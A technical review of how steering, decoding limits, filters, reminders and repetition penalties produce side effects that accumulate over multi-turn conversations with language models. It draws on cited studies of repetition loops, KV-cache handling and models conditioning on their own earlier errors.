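# How the side effects of steering, decoding limits and safety filters build up over long conversations

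## How a changed reply becomes part of the next input

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Companies that run chat assistants on these models often want to change how an assistant behaves without retraining it. They can do this with an inference-time intervention, which is applied while the model runs and leaves its weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged. The intervention may change the numbers the model computes internally, limit the words available to it, filter its replies or add text to its input. It may also have side effects, which are unintended changes in the output, such as more repetition or a narrower vocabulary.

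A side effect may be too small to matter in a single reply but still affect later ones, because the model computes each reply from text that includes its earlier replies. If the second reply is slightly repetitive, that repetition becomes part of the input for the third. Over later turns the flaw may fade, settle at some level or grow, and a test of only one reply cannot show which will happen.

### From tokens to turns

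A model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic at Alibaba's cloud service, describes two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and produces one token. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each from the prompt plus every token generated so far, until it produces a special end token. So even within one reply, an odd word choice early on becomes part of the input for every later token.

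A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. The model keeps no memory between turns, so each time the user writes, the serving software gives it the context, which is all the earlier messages and replies followed by the new message. The context includes any replies that an intervention altered, and nothing marks them as altered.

In the consumer traffic that Wang and colleagues analysed, 54% of requests were single-turn, the 90th percentile was five turns, and the longest conversation had 232 turns. History takes up a lot of room in longer conversations. Multi-turn requests averaged 5,953 tokens, counting input and output, compared with 973 for single-turn requests.

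### What the model stores about earlier tokens

Inside the model, a list of numbers represents each token at each layer. This list is the token's activation. Layers pass information between tokens by a mechanism called attention, which computes three further lists from each activation: a query, a key and a value. To work out what a new token takes from earlier ones, the model compares the new token's query *q* with each earlier key *k*ⱼ, turns the match into a weight, and averages the earlier values *v*ⱼ with those weights:

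weight of token j = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √d), output = Σ(weight × *v*ⱼ) / Σ(weight)

Here d is the length of the key. An earlier token's key determines how much that token counts, and its value determines what it contributes.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when new tokens arrive, so serving software stores them in the attention cache, or KV cache, instead of recomputing them at every step.

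### Four kinds of intervention

An online shop that wants its support assistant to be friendlier could use steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's activations. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. Engineers run pairs of texts, one friendly and one curt, through the model and average the differences between their activations at some layer to get a steering vector *s*. While the model writes, the software replaces the activation *h* at that layer with *h* + *c*·*s*, where the coefficient *c* sets the strength. Side effects can be clear even in single replies. In one test in *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), full steering raised a score for repeated three-token sequences from 0.01 to 0.12 and cut the share of distinct two-token sequences from 0.91 to 0.62.

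The shop may also want to keep swear words out of the replies. A decoding limit does this by removing certain tokens from the choices at each step, but its side effects can be harder to foresee. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested a ban on eight words, including "Wait", "But" and "Maybe", that a small reasoning model tended to use when it started re-checking its mathematics. With the words banned at the start of paragraphs, the model switched to Chinese and kept checking its work on one problem about the area of an ellipse. Banning them everywhere in the text cut the length of answers by 30.5% and accuracy by about five percentage points.

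A filter is a separate program that inspects whole messages from the user or the model, and blocks them or replaces them with a stock refusal. The shop might use one to catch replies that contain card numbers. If the filter mistakes an order number for a card number, the customer gets an apology instead of an answer. If the shop saves that apology in the conversation, it becomes part of the model's input at the next turn.

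Finally, the shop can add reminders, such as an instruction, inserted every few turns, to discuss only orders and returns. As a side effect, the assistant might keep bringing up returns with a customer who asked about something else.

### The text path and the cache path

All four interventions can affect later turns through the text path, in which an intervention changes a reply, the changed reply becomes part of the context, and the model computes its next reply from that context.

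Steering can also affect later tokens through the cache (the cache path). The software adds the vector to an activation, and the layers above compute that token's keys and values from the altered activation. These keys and values are stored in the cache, and the model uses them when processing later tokens. So a steered token can affect later ones even when its word is the same one the unsteered model would have chosen.

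Belitsky and colleagues argue that steering is unstable because its effects carry forward through the cache. An added vector affects the remaining layers and future tokens. If the software steers those tokens too, the vector affects them twice, once directly and once through attention. They propose editing the cache only once, after the prompt. The argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on how the computation is structured. Their experiments used reasoning benchmarks and did not follow a conversation over many turns.

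In ordinary use, the two paths operate together. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered a model only at the last token of a request for drug-synthesis instructions. The model began its reply with "Sorry" and refused, with no further steering. The altered activation may have sustained the refusal, or the word "Sorry" may have, since few texts that begin that way continue with instructions. Zhu and Zhu name both possibilities and say that their experiments do not distinguish between them.

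To isolate the effect of steering that passes through the cache, Vitenko kept the words fixed and ran 789 steered answers, 1.93 million tokens in all, through the model twice, once with the steering vector added at paragraph breaks and once without. Except at tokens directly after a break, any difference in a token's probability had to come through the cache. The differences were small, with the ratio of the two probabilities between 0.8 and 1.2 for 99.1% of those tokens. But the test covers only single answers, and the steering was applied to only about 1% of tokens. Steering at every token alters far more cache entries.

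### When the cache outlives a turn

The cache path reaches the next turn only if the server keeps the cache between turns, as servers often do. *SwiftCache* (2026) describes this practice, in which the server computes keys and values for the new message and reuses the stored ones for the history. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, kept the cache this way through 20-turn conversations, so their steering could act by both paths.

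Memory limits how long a server can keep the cache. Wang and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which software moves cached blocks from the graphics processor to ordinary memory when the processor fills up, and deletes them when ordinary memory is also full. Many systems evict the blocks that have gone unused longest. In the consumer traffic, 80% of reuses came within ten minutes, so a conversation resumed the next morning is unlikely to still be cached. According to *Cost-Efficient Large Language Model Serving for Multi-turn Conversations with CachedAttention* (2024), older engines generally discarded the cache once a conversation went idle and recomputed all of it when the user returned.

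Some services rebuild the cache at every turn, even when the user replies quickly. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a design now standard in large deployments, in which one group of machines handles prefill and another handles decoding. The prefill machines send keys and values to the decoding machines, but a decoding machine cannot send back the cache for the reply it has just written. At the next turn, a prefill machine therefore recomputes the whole conversation from its text. Li and colleagues propose sending some later turns straight to the decoding machine, which can reuse the cache it already holds. Other systems add a separate store for caches.

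Rebuilding the cache can change how steering carries over between turns. If the software adds the steering vector only while the model generates, the rebuilt cache contains what an unsteered model would compute from the steered reply, so the earlier steering affects later turns only through the reply's text. If the software also adds the vector during prefill, the rebuilt cache again contains altered entries. Two companies could therefore use the same model and the same steering vector and see different behaviour at turn 20 because their servers manage memory differently.

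A cache can also carry over in a degraded form, because some systems save memory by compressing the stored history before each new turn. *FlowKV* (2025) points out that after T turns, the entries for the opening instructions have been compressed T times, each time from the previous compressed version. The text of the instructions hasn't changed, so any harm from the compression begins in the cache.

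### A simple model of accumulation

Suppose a researcher scores one side effect of an intervention, such as the percentage of sentences that repeat earlier ones. Let x(t) be the number of points by which the score after t turns exceeds that of a comparable conversation without the intervention. The comparison is needed because some scores rise even without the intervention. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracks sentences that closely resemble one from an earlier turn, and four-word sequences that have occurred before. Both measures tend to rise as the conversation gets longer because there is more earlier text to match, so the study also reports results for unsteered conversations.

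The simplest rule for how x changes from turn to turn is

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + b

where b is the side effect that the intervention adds at each turn, and g is the carry-over, the fraction of one turn's deviation still present at the next. The carry-over lumps the text path and the cache path together. Starting from x(0) = 0, the first turns give

x(1) = b  
x(2) = b + gb  
x(3) = b + gb + g²b

and after t turns x(t) = b(1 + g + g² + … + g^(t−1)). Multiplying this sum by g and subtracting the result from the original cancels every term except the first and the last, which leaves (1 − g)·x(t) = b(1 − g^t). Hence, for any g other than 1,

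x(t) = b(1 − g^t)/(1 − g)

When g lies between 0 and 1, g^t shrinks towards zero and x(t) approaches a plateau of b/(1 − g), where each turn loses as much of the deviation as it adds. When g equals 1, none of the deviation fades, and x(t) is b times t. When g is above 1, each turn enlarges the deviation left by earlier turns, so there is no plateau.

With b set at 2 points, the rule gives these values:

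| Carry-over g | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 20 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 9.0 | 16.1 | 25.7 | 40 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 | none |
| 1.1 | 2 | 12.2 | 31.9 | 114.5 | none |

All four cases look the same after one turn. After five turns, the cases with carry-overs of 0.95 and 1.1 differ by only about three points, which noise in a short test could easily hide. By turn 20, the 0.95 case has reached about 26 points and the 1.1 case about 115. The 0.95 case is then less than two thirds of the way to its plateau and still rising by about 0.7 points a turn.

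Reducing either b or g limits the damage. Halving b halves the plateau, and so does cutting g from 0.95 to 0.9, because that doubles the share of the deviation that disappears each turn. If the intervention stops, b drops to zero and the remaining deviation is multiplied by g each turn. When g is 0.2, the deviation is almost gone after two turns, but when g is 0.95, more than a third of it remains after 20.

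The closest published counterpart is *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers measured how far a model's next-token probabilities departed from those of a stronger reference model given the same conversation. In their equation, the departure changes at each turn by a systematic amount that depends on its current size, plus random noise, minus the effect of any reminder. They fitted a straight line with intercept a and slope b to the turn-to-turn change and took the plateau to be −a/b. In the notation above, b is g − 1 and a is the amount added each turn, so the two plateau formulas agree. They also derived a bound in which the distance from the plateau shrinks like λ^t, with λ below 1, down to a margin set by the noise. The plateaus they measured, with and without reminders, are for drift that arises in ordinary conversation, so the amount added each turn is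 not the side effect of an intervention.

The recurrence is a tool for interpreting experiments, and real conversations may not be linear. For example, it can predict a value of 115 percent for a measure that cannot exceed 100. The carry-over may rise with the deviation, so that a mildly repetitive conversation recovers but a badly repetitive one does not. A user who complains about a strange answer may bring the next one closer to normal. Different side effects of the same intervention can also have different carry-overs, so tone may recover in a turn or two while repetition builds.

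The word "compounding" is common in this literature but imprecise. Belitsky and colleagues use it for small changes that build up into oversteering, and Dongre and colleagues use it for the errors that supposedly make drift grow without limit. In the terms above, it covers both a side effect that levels off at 20 times its single-turn size and one that never levels off.

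## Repetition loops and the penalties used against them

A language model can get stuck repeating one sentence even without steering or a required output format, though either can make a loop more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, gave a model a few lines about a lunar crater and let it continue by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The model wrote a sentence about the crater's age and one about its location, then repeated the second sentence over and over. People almost never write like this, and in the Wikipedia articles the model was trained on, only about 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

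To find out what kept the loop going, the researchers gave the model repeated sentences. For example, they gave it several copies of "I love oranges", followed by "I love", and recorded the probability of "oranges" as the next word. They used 3,000 sentences, a third from Wikipedia, a third from books and a third made of random words, with up to 100 copies of each. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The probability rose with almost every added copy until it levelled off. It rose faster for ordinary sentences, which had higher probabilities to begin with, than for random ones. Greedy decoding favours high-probability sentences, so it tends to produce the text most likely to start a loop.

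A plateau in the deviation does not guarantee safety. In a repetition loop, the deviation stops growing only once another copy of the repeated passage has become the likely next output, and by then the text is useless.

The model in that experiment had only 750 million parameters, but much larger models still loop. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) covers ten models writing very long texts. In a test on eight of them, including Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b, 95–100% of the texts fell into loops when tokens were chosen with the usual amount of randomness.

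### Attention during a loop

Attention runs in many parallel copies, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that during a loop some heads put most of their weight on a short stretch of the latest text. Their explanation starts from how these models encode position, which affects the match between a query and a key only through the distance between the two tokens. If the text repeats every 12 tokens, the current query is nearly the same as the one 12 tokens ago, and the keys at each distance before it are nearly the same too. The attention output therefore hardly changes from one cycle to the next, so the model keeps predicting the same continuation.

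Xu, Wu and colleagues also blame reuse of the attention cache. But in an unmodified model, the cache holds what the model would recompute from the same text, so rebuilding it would not end the loop. The cache matters more when a shortage of memory forces the software to discard entries. Some systems keep the entries that have received the most attention, which during a loop are the repeated ones. On one set of test prompts, such a system raised the share of looping outputs from about 94% to almost 100%. On the other set, every output looped even with the full cache.

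LoopGuard, a remedy for repetition loops, monitors the last 256 tokens for three warning signs: few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a run of very confident predictions. If at least two appear and the repetition persists, it deletes part of the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a small sample of the older text, and some of the recent text with the repeated blocks removed.

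In tests on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B, LoopGuard cut the share of looping outputs from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%. The prompts were designed to cause loops, and outputs could run to 2,500 tokens. Timing made a large difference, since a version that pruned the cache constantly left 79.8% of outputs looping. On a question-answering test, the score was slightly higher with LoopGuard than with the full cache (53.6 against 50.5), so the deletions did no visible harm there.

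These were single outputs. In a conversation, the model could get the repeated text back as input, because LoopGuard deletes cache entries but leaves the repeated words in the transcript. This happens if the server rebuilds the cache from the transcript at the next turn.

### Loops that build up during a conversation

The best evidence from long conversations comes from speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) studies models that listen and speak at the same time. Two of them, Moshi and PersonaPlex, process 12.5 frames of audio a second and keep only the latest 3,000 frames, or four minutes. Their input includes everything they said in that time.

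The researchers held 40 scripted conversations with each model, playing it one side of a recorded human conversation for up to an hour. They also held 40 free-running conversations of up to 20 minutes, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash responded through a synthetic voice. They counted a loop when at least 30% of the four-word sequences in a 32-word stretch were repeats and the next stretch also met that threshold.

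PersonaPlex looped in 36 of the 40 scripted conversations, after 10.3 minutes on average, and Moshi in 26, after 19.6 minutes. In the free-running conversations, Gemini had instructions to react to odd or repetitive remarks as a friend would, such as by asking "you okay?" or changing the subject. PersonaPlex still looped in 35 of 40. Moshi looped in only 5, but these conversations stopped at 20 minutes, around when its loops typically began in the scripted conversations.

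For each PersonaPlex run, Kim and colleagues identified the word that dominated the loop and tracked its share of the model's speech over time. That share began to rise before the loop started and kept rising afterwards. This is consistent with a gradual build-up, in which the model repeats a word it has already been using more and more often. But the researchers chose each word because it later became dominant, so some rise was to be expected.

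A second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose the word in advance. They took 20 conversations per model, stopped each at least 30 seconds before its loop began, and forced the model to say "purple" between 0 and 32 times. Nobody had used the word in the previous two minutes. They then let the model speak freely for 20 seconds. Neither model said "purple" without insertions. In PersonaPlex, "purple" rose sharply as a share of the words over the first four insertions and then more slowly, reaching 28.4% after 32. In Moshi, it stayed below 10% at every number of insertions.

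The experiment shows that repeating a word can make a model use it more, and that the strength of this feedback varies widely between models. All the conversations later looped, so the effect may be weaker at ordinary moments.

The loops have at least one cause besides word feedback. Both models also fell silent and produced gibberish, and the researchers linked these failures to the moment when the sliding window discards the first cache entry. Keeping that entry prevented gibberish in every run. It also reduced the number of Moshi conversations with loops from 26 of 40 to 4, so losing the entry must contribute to repetition in that model. It helped much less in PersonaPlex, where 34 of 40 conversations still looped within 20 minutes.

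### How the penalties work

The usual remedy for repetition loops is to make tokens less likely once they have appeared. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every candidate token, and a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Subtracting 1 from a token's score therefore divides its odds by about 2.7.

OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide gives one formula for two penalties:

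new score = score − *c*·α_frequency − [1 if *c* > 0, otherwise 0]·α_presence

Here *c* is the number of times the token has occurred. The frequency penalty grows each time the token is used, while the presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount once the token has appeared. OpenAI suggests values of about 0.1 to 1 to reduce repetition somewhat, and warns that raising them towards 2 can noticeably lower quality.

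The multiplicative penalty, which most software calls simply the repetition penalty, works differently. For any token that has already appeared,

new score = score / θ if the score is zero or more, and score × θ if it is negative

Typical values of θ are 1.1 to 1.3. The penalty is the same whether a token has appeared once or 200 times.

Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, found a flaw in this rule. Adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the penalty. At θ = 1.3, a token with a score of 20 loses 4.6 points, while one with a score of 5 loses only 1.2. Hollows ran five models twice at this setting, once with 5 added to every score and once with 5 subtracted. Between 58% and 96% of the chosen tokens differed. These figures mostly show that the runs diverged early, because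 two texts that differ in one word soon differ almost everywhere, but the runs should have been identical. The flaw also means that the same θ can be mild in one model and severe in another. The frequency and presence penalties do not have this flaw, because they subtract the same amount whatever the score.

All three penalties also discourage necessary repetition. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) gives function words and names as examples. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Frequency and presence penalties and function words*, a user pointed out that the documentation mentions no exemption for such words.

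Hollows measured how repetition penalties damage JSON, a data format that repeats the same brackets, commas and quotation marks. A multiplicative penalty of 1.1 cut the share of valid outputs only from 97% to 95.5%, but a penalty of 1.3 cut it to 23%.

### Which turns the software counts

A penalty can build up over a conversation only if the software counts tokens from earlier turns. In the formula in OpenAI's guide, *c* is how often the token "was sampled prior to the current position". The model never samples the user's words, and it receives its own earlier replies as input. The count therefore most likely covers only the current reply, though the guide does not mention earlier turns.

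Other documentation is clearer about which text the penalties count. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the frequency penalty applies to tokens that recur in the generated text. The reference pages of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, describe the count for Google's models as covering the response so far. According to the *sampling params* of vLLM, an open-source server, its frequency and presence penalties count only generated text, but its multiplicative penalty also counts the prompt. In a chat, the prompt contains all the earlier turns.

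The multiplicative penalty in Hugging Face's widely used library also covers the prompt, because the code, which Hollows reproduces, applies it to every token in the input.

Some programs count a fixed number of recent tokens instead. llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, looks back 64 tokens by default, and setting the window to −1 is meant to cover the whole context. Ollama, another program for running models locally, has the same default and the same −1 setting, according to LangChain. Hollows found that in the version of llama.cpp he tested, −1 turned the penalty off without warning.

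These programs, then, do not normally apply a frequency penalty that builds up across turns. Someone would have to turn on the penalty in a program like llama.cpp and widen its window, or write custom code. Where the programs count earlier turns by default, they use the multiplicative penalty, which does not depend on how often a word has occurred.

### Why the same setting can be harmless or ruinous

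Suppose a frequency penalty of 0.1 is in force, and the model would normally choose "the" with a probability of 90%. If the competing words have no deductions of their own, the probability falls as follows:

| Times "the" has been counted | Points deducted | Probability of "the" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 20 | 2 | 55% |
| 50 | 5 | 6% |
| 200 | 20 | 0.000002% |

Roughly one word in 20 in English is "the", so a 150-word reply contains it seven or eight times. With a repetition penalty based on that count, the model would still usually choose "the" where it is needed, even at the end of the reply. If the count restarts with the next reply, the penalty also returns to zero.

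If the software counts the whole conversation, "the" reaches a count of 200 after about 4,000 words. That is about 5,300 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb of 0.75 words per token, which is not unusual for a conversation of several turns. By then "the" has lost 20 points, and the model will almost never choose it. Competing words lose points too, but most are much rarer. A word that had occurred 30 times would lose 3 points, 17 fewer than "the".

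The count would probably not reach 200 if the penalty had been active from the start, because "the" becomes rarer as its deduction grows. As a rough model, suppose each use multiplies the word's later rate of use by e^(−0.1). The count after *n* words is then 10·ln(1 + 0.005*n*), or about 30 after 4,000 words. By that point the model would be using "the" at about a twentieth of the normal rate, and its English would already be badly broken. A count of 200 is more likely when the software also counts text that the penalty did not shape, such as a long document the user has pasted in.

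Counting a word's uses only within a window of recent tokens caps the deduction. At its normal rate, "the" appears two or three times in 64 tokens, for a deduction of about 0.24 points. In 512 tokens it appears about 19 times and loses 1.9 points, and in 4,096 tokens it appears about 154 times and loses 15. Without a window, the deduction keeps growing because no earlier use drops out of the count, which corresponds to a carry-over of 1 in the simple model of accumulation.

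But short windows also cause problems. A passage that repeats every 100 tokens can escape a 64-token window, because each word has left the window by the time it appears again. In Hollows's JSON test, 12% of outputs were valid with llama.cpp's default window, compared with 29% otherwise. Hollows attributes this to the short window concentrating the penalty on recent punctuation, which the model has to reuse to follow the format.

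Users sometimes widen the window to stop loops. In a forum thread about looping in a Google model, *Gemma4*, one user reported good results from looking back 4,096 tokens with a multiplicative penalty of only 1.08. With that type of penalty, a wider window penalises more words, but the penalty on each word does not grow with the number of times it appears.

A repetition penalty can stop working once it applies to most of the tokens a model commonly uses. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a model with a vocabulary of only 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. The model looped on real inputs of 16,000 tokens, and frequency and presence penalties had no effect. Every common byte had appeared within a few steps, so the penalty lowered all their scores together. This explanation fits the presence penalty best, since a frequency penalty would still lower common bytes more than rare ones.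 A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens is much further from this limit, but it gets closer as a conversation grows.

### What tests of penalties have found

The arithmetic of a frequency penalty is established, but no published experiment appears to have measured the size of its effect over a long text conversation.

The closest measurements are again from Kim and colleagues, who applied a multiplicative penalty to the words among PersonaPlex's last 512. They ran 40 scripted conversations of 20 minutes in each condition, always keeping the first cache entry:

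| Condition | Conversations with a loop | Conversations with a long silence | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 34 | 4 | 158.7 |
| Standard penalty | 5 | 21 | 126.9 |
| Penalty with total word probability restored | 2 | 13 | 69.3 |
| The same, with a correction for long silences | 0 | 5 | 76.8 |

The standard penalty stopped most of the loops but made long silences five times as common. When a speech model is not talking, it produces a special silence token, and penalising words made this token relatively more likely. Raising all word scores by the same amount restored the total probability of speaking. A further correction lowered the silence token's score when the model had been silent for a long time and the user was quiet. In the final version, the model spoke at close to its early rate of 82.8 words a minute, measured before any loops or silences.

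The researchers also had 15 people compare short clips from Moshi with and without this final version of the penalty. Around the second minute, listeners tended to prefer the speech without it, and the preference was clear for intelligibility and for fit with the conversation. Around the tenth minute, they tended to prefer the speech with it, and around the eighteenth there was no clear preference. The penalty's drawbacks were therefore most noticeable at the start, when there was little repetition to remove. This is weak evidence, because each stage had only 11 to 14 pairs of clips. We can also infer little from it about a frequency penalty over a whole chat, since this penalty had a limited window and ignored how often each word had occurred.

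In many chat formats, the token that ends a reply also closes every earlier message. A penalty that counts tokens across the whole context could therefore make the model less likely to produce that token, and replies might run longer than they should. The Hugging Face code does not exempt this token from the penalty. The size of the effect on reply length has not been measured.

Loop counts alone can make a penalty look better than it is. When Kim and colleagues raised the penalty's strength to 2.0, PersonaPlex had no loops and only one long silence in 40 conversations, but it spoke 244 words a minute, about three times its normal rate. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem* includes a similar result for text. A penalty called DRY, which lowers the scores of tokens that would extend a sequence already in the text, cut the loop rate from 95–100% to 27–38%. The texts became more varied,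 but their quality ratings moved by at most 0.2 points in either direction.

Automatic scores based on predictability can be even more misleading. Perplexity, a common one, measures how well a language model predicts a text, and repetitive text scores well because it is easy to predict. In *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that perplexity scores improved as texts became more repetitive. A test that tracked only perplexity could therefore give a conversation better scores as it fell into a loop.

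Developers can also stop a reply once it starts to loop, without changing the word scores. vLLM has an option that ends generation when a phrase has repeated a set number of times. This avoids the side effects of a penalty, but the unfinished reply already contains several copies of the phrase. Unless the application removes them, they become part of the input for the next turn. Xu, Liu and colleagues found in their experiments that a single copy was usually enough to make another more likely.

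## How a model's earlier replies change its later ones

A model can pick up wrong answers, old code and habits of style from its earlier replies, as well as repeated words, which are easy to spot in a transcript. Several research groups have studied this in models without steering, filters or repetition penalties, where an earlier reply can affect a later one only through the text path.

### Errors planted in a running total

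In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that is easy at every step. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each user message gave one word, and the model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

The researchers scored each turn by whether the model changed its own previous total by the right amount, so one error did not make every later turn count as wrong. For example, if the total should be 40 but the model gave 45, and the next word stands for −12, an answer of 33 counts as correct because it is 12 less than 45.

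All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Even if the error rate stayed constant, long runs would be likely to contain a mistake, because a model that gets each turn right with probability *p* has a *p*^t chance of getting t turns in a row right. At *p* = 0.99, that chance drops below 50% at turn 69.

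The growing context could explain this, since models often do worse with longer inputs. Earlier mistakes could also make new ones more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To tell the two apart, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. They varied the share of wrong answers but kept the number of earlier turns the same.

Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors. Because they planted the errors themselves, a hard stretch of the task cannot fully explain this fall. They suggest that, because models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, a history of wrong totals may work like a set of bad examples.

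Larger models were better at handling long histories but not at handling errors in them. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. A long test with an error-free history would therefore have overstated these models' safety.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking mode on. In this mode, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the software removes that reasoning from the history at later turns. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that training for this mode, which rewards correct answers, may weaken the model's tendency to continue patterns in the context. Removing the old reasoning may also leave less to copy. They found no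 references to earlier answers in the models' reasoning.

Simpler remedies worked less well. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Telling the Gemma3 models to check the previous total helped at first, but the checks filled the context and accuracy later fell more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from the same instruction and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.

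Sinha and colleagues deleted old turns from Gemma3-12B's context, and the fewer recent turns they left, the longer the model kept the total correct. The task suits this method unusually well because it requires only the last total and the dictionary. Deleting turns also shortens the context, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from removing errors.

The researchers also looked for this effect outside arithmetic, in published records of failed runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. They judged that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general research tasks, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. These estimates are rough, since the record of a single run isn't enough to tell whether an agent repeated a mistake because it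 copied the earlier one or because it lacked the ability to do better.

### A wrong number that stays wrong

An error can also persist without making the model worse at the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, from the same model family, with thinking mode off. The model received up to 400 ledger records, one per message, and had to include a running count of them in each reply. It made no counting errors in 8,000 replies across 20 runs.

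Serval then raised the count by 10 in one of the model's own replies, at about record 100. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number, and 16 to 20 records later its count was still 10 too high.

Those later replies would all be correct under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, because each adds 1 to the number before it. The two studies therefore measured different kinds of carry-over. In the ledger, the planted error stayed the same size, which corresponds to a carry-over of 1 with nothing added at later turns. Planted errors in the running-total task raised the rate of new errors, and that kind of feedback can make a flaw grow.

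When every later message included the correct count, the model returned to it within two records in all 20 runs. A single correction was less dependable. In another experiment, Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each message, and the model miscounted within 200 records in 15 of 20 runs. Adding the correct count to every message prevented all counting errors. With neutral text of the same length instead, the model miscounted in 19 of 20 runs.

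Serval also tried giving the correct count just once, right after the first error. Of the 15 runs with an error, five never recovered, one recovered for a few records, four recovered and later relapsed, and four stayed correct to the end. The remaining run ended too soon to judge.

The software added the irrelevant text only to the current message and never stored it in the history, but the miscounts it caused stayed in the model's replies. An intervention that adds text to the input can cause lasting errors in the same way. Even repeating the task's own rules before each record led to miscounts in six of eight runs.

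Some late errors have other causes. The model also had to flag any code it had seen before, and it got worse at this after record 200. When Serval counted only the parts of runs that were free of earlier mistakes, the error rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 records to 5 in 385. The error counts are small, but a second machine gave almost the same result.

### Real chats with the replies taken out

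A model has good reason to use its last reply when keeping a running total, but not when answering many of the questions in ordinary chats. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took 350 real conversations of five to ten turns from two public collections and had four models answer each user message after the first. The models were Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2.

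Each model answered once with the full history and once with each of four reduced versions. A fifth model, GPT-5, compared the answers in pairs and chose the one of higher quality and the one that stayed more on topic, or declared a tie. One of the researchers checked 80 of these verdicts by hand and agreed with more than 90% of them. The table gives the number of models that did about as well as with the full history:

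| History given to the model | On topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of replies | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Last exchange only | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| User messages only | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing before the current message | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"About as well" is a generous standard here. It includes losses to the full history if the confidence intervals for the two win rates were at most ten percentage points apart, so the win rates themselves could differ by more. Still, summaries and the last exchange performed well with roughly an eighth of the text. Summaries often did better than the full history and shortened the median answer by about 25%.

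The content of the user messages explains much of this. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the messages, and 36.4% were new requests that a reader could understand without the rest of the chat. Removing the earlier replies made little difference for these requests. Another 30.5% were follow-ups with concrete feedback, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, and the remaining 33.1% were follow-ups without concrete feedback.

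Removing replies did the most harm on follow-ups. In one chat, a user asked for references and then wrote that the second one was not working. A model cannot identify that reference if its earlier list is missing from the input. On both kinds of follow-up, answers written without the earlier replies won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2.

Keeping the replies also made some later ones worse. Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, made-up information and habits of style that spread from one reply to later ones. In one example, a user asked for code based on UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a flat map, and three turns later asked for code based on a different method, t-SNE. With the UMAP code in its context, the model copied a distance setting from it into the t-SNE code, which introduced a bug. Without the UMAP code, the model wrote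 the t-SNE code correctly.

To estimate how common this is, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for such cases in 729 replies by GPT-5.2. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%), in 59 of 150 conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 had stuck to the content or form of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else.

Next they took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Claude Haiku flagged none of the new answers. This suggests that context length was not the cause, though a large drop was likely anyway because the model could not carry over errors from replies that had been removed. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". It treated text from elsewhere as its own, and would presumably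 do the same with a reply altered by an intervention.

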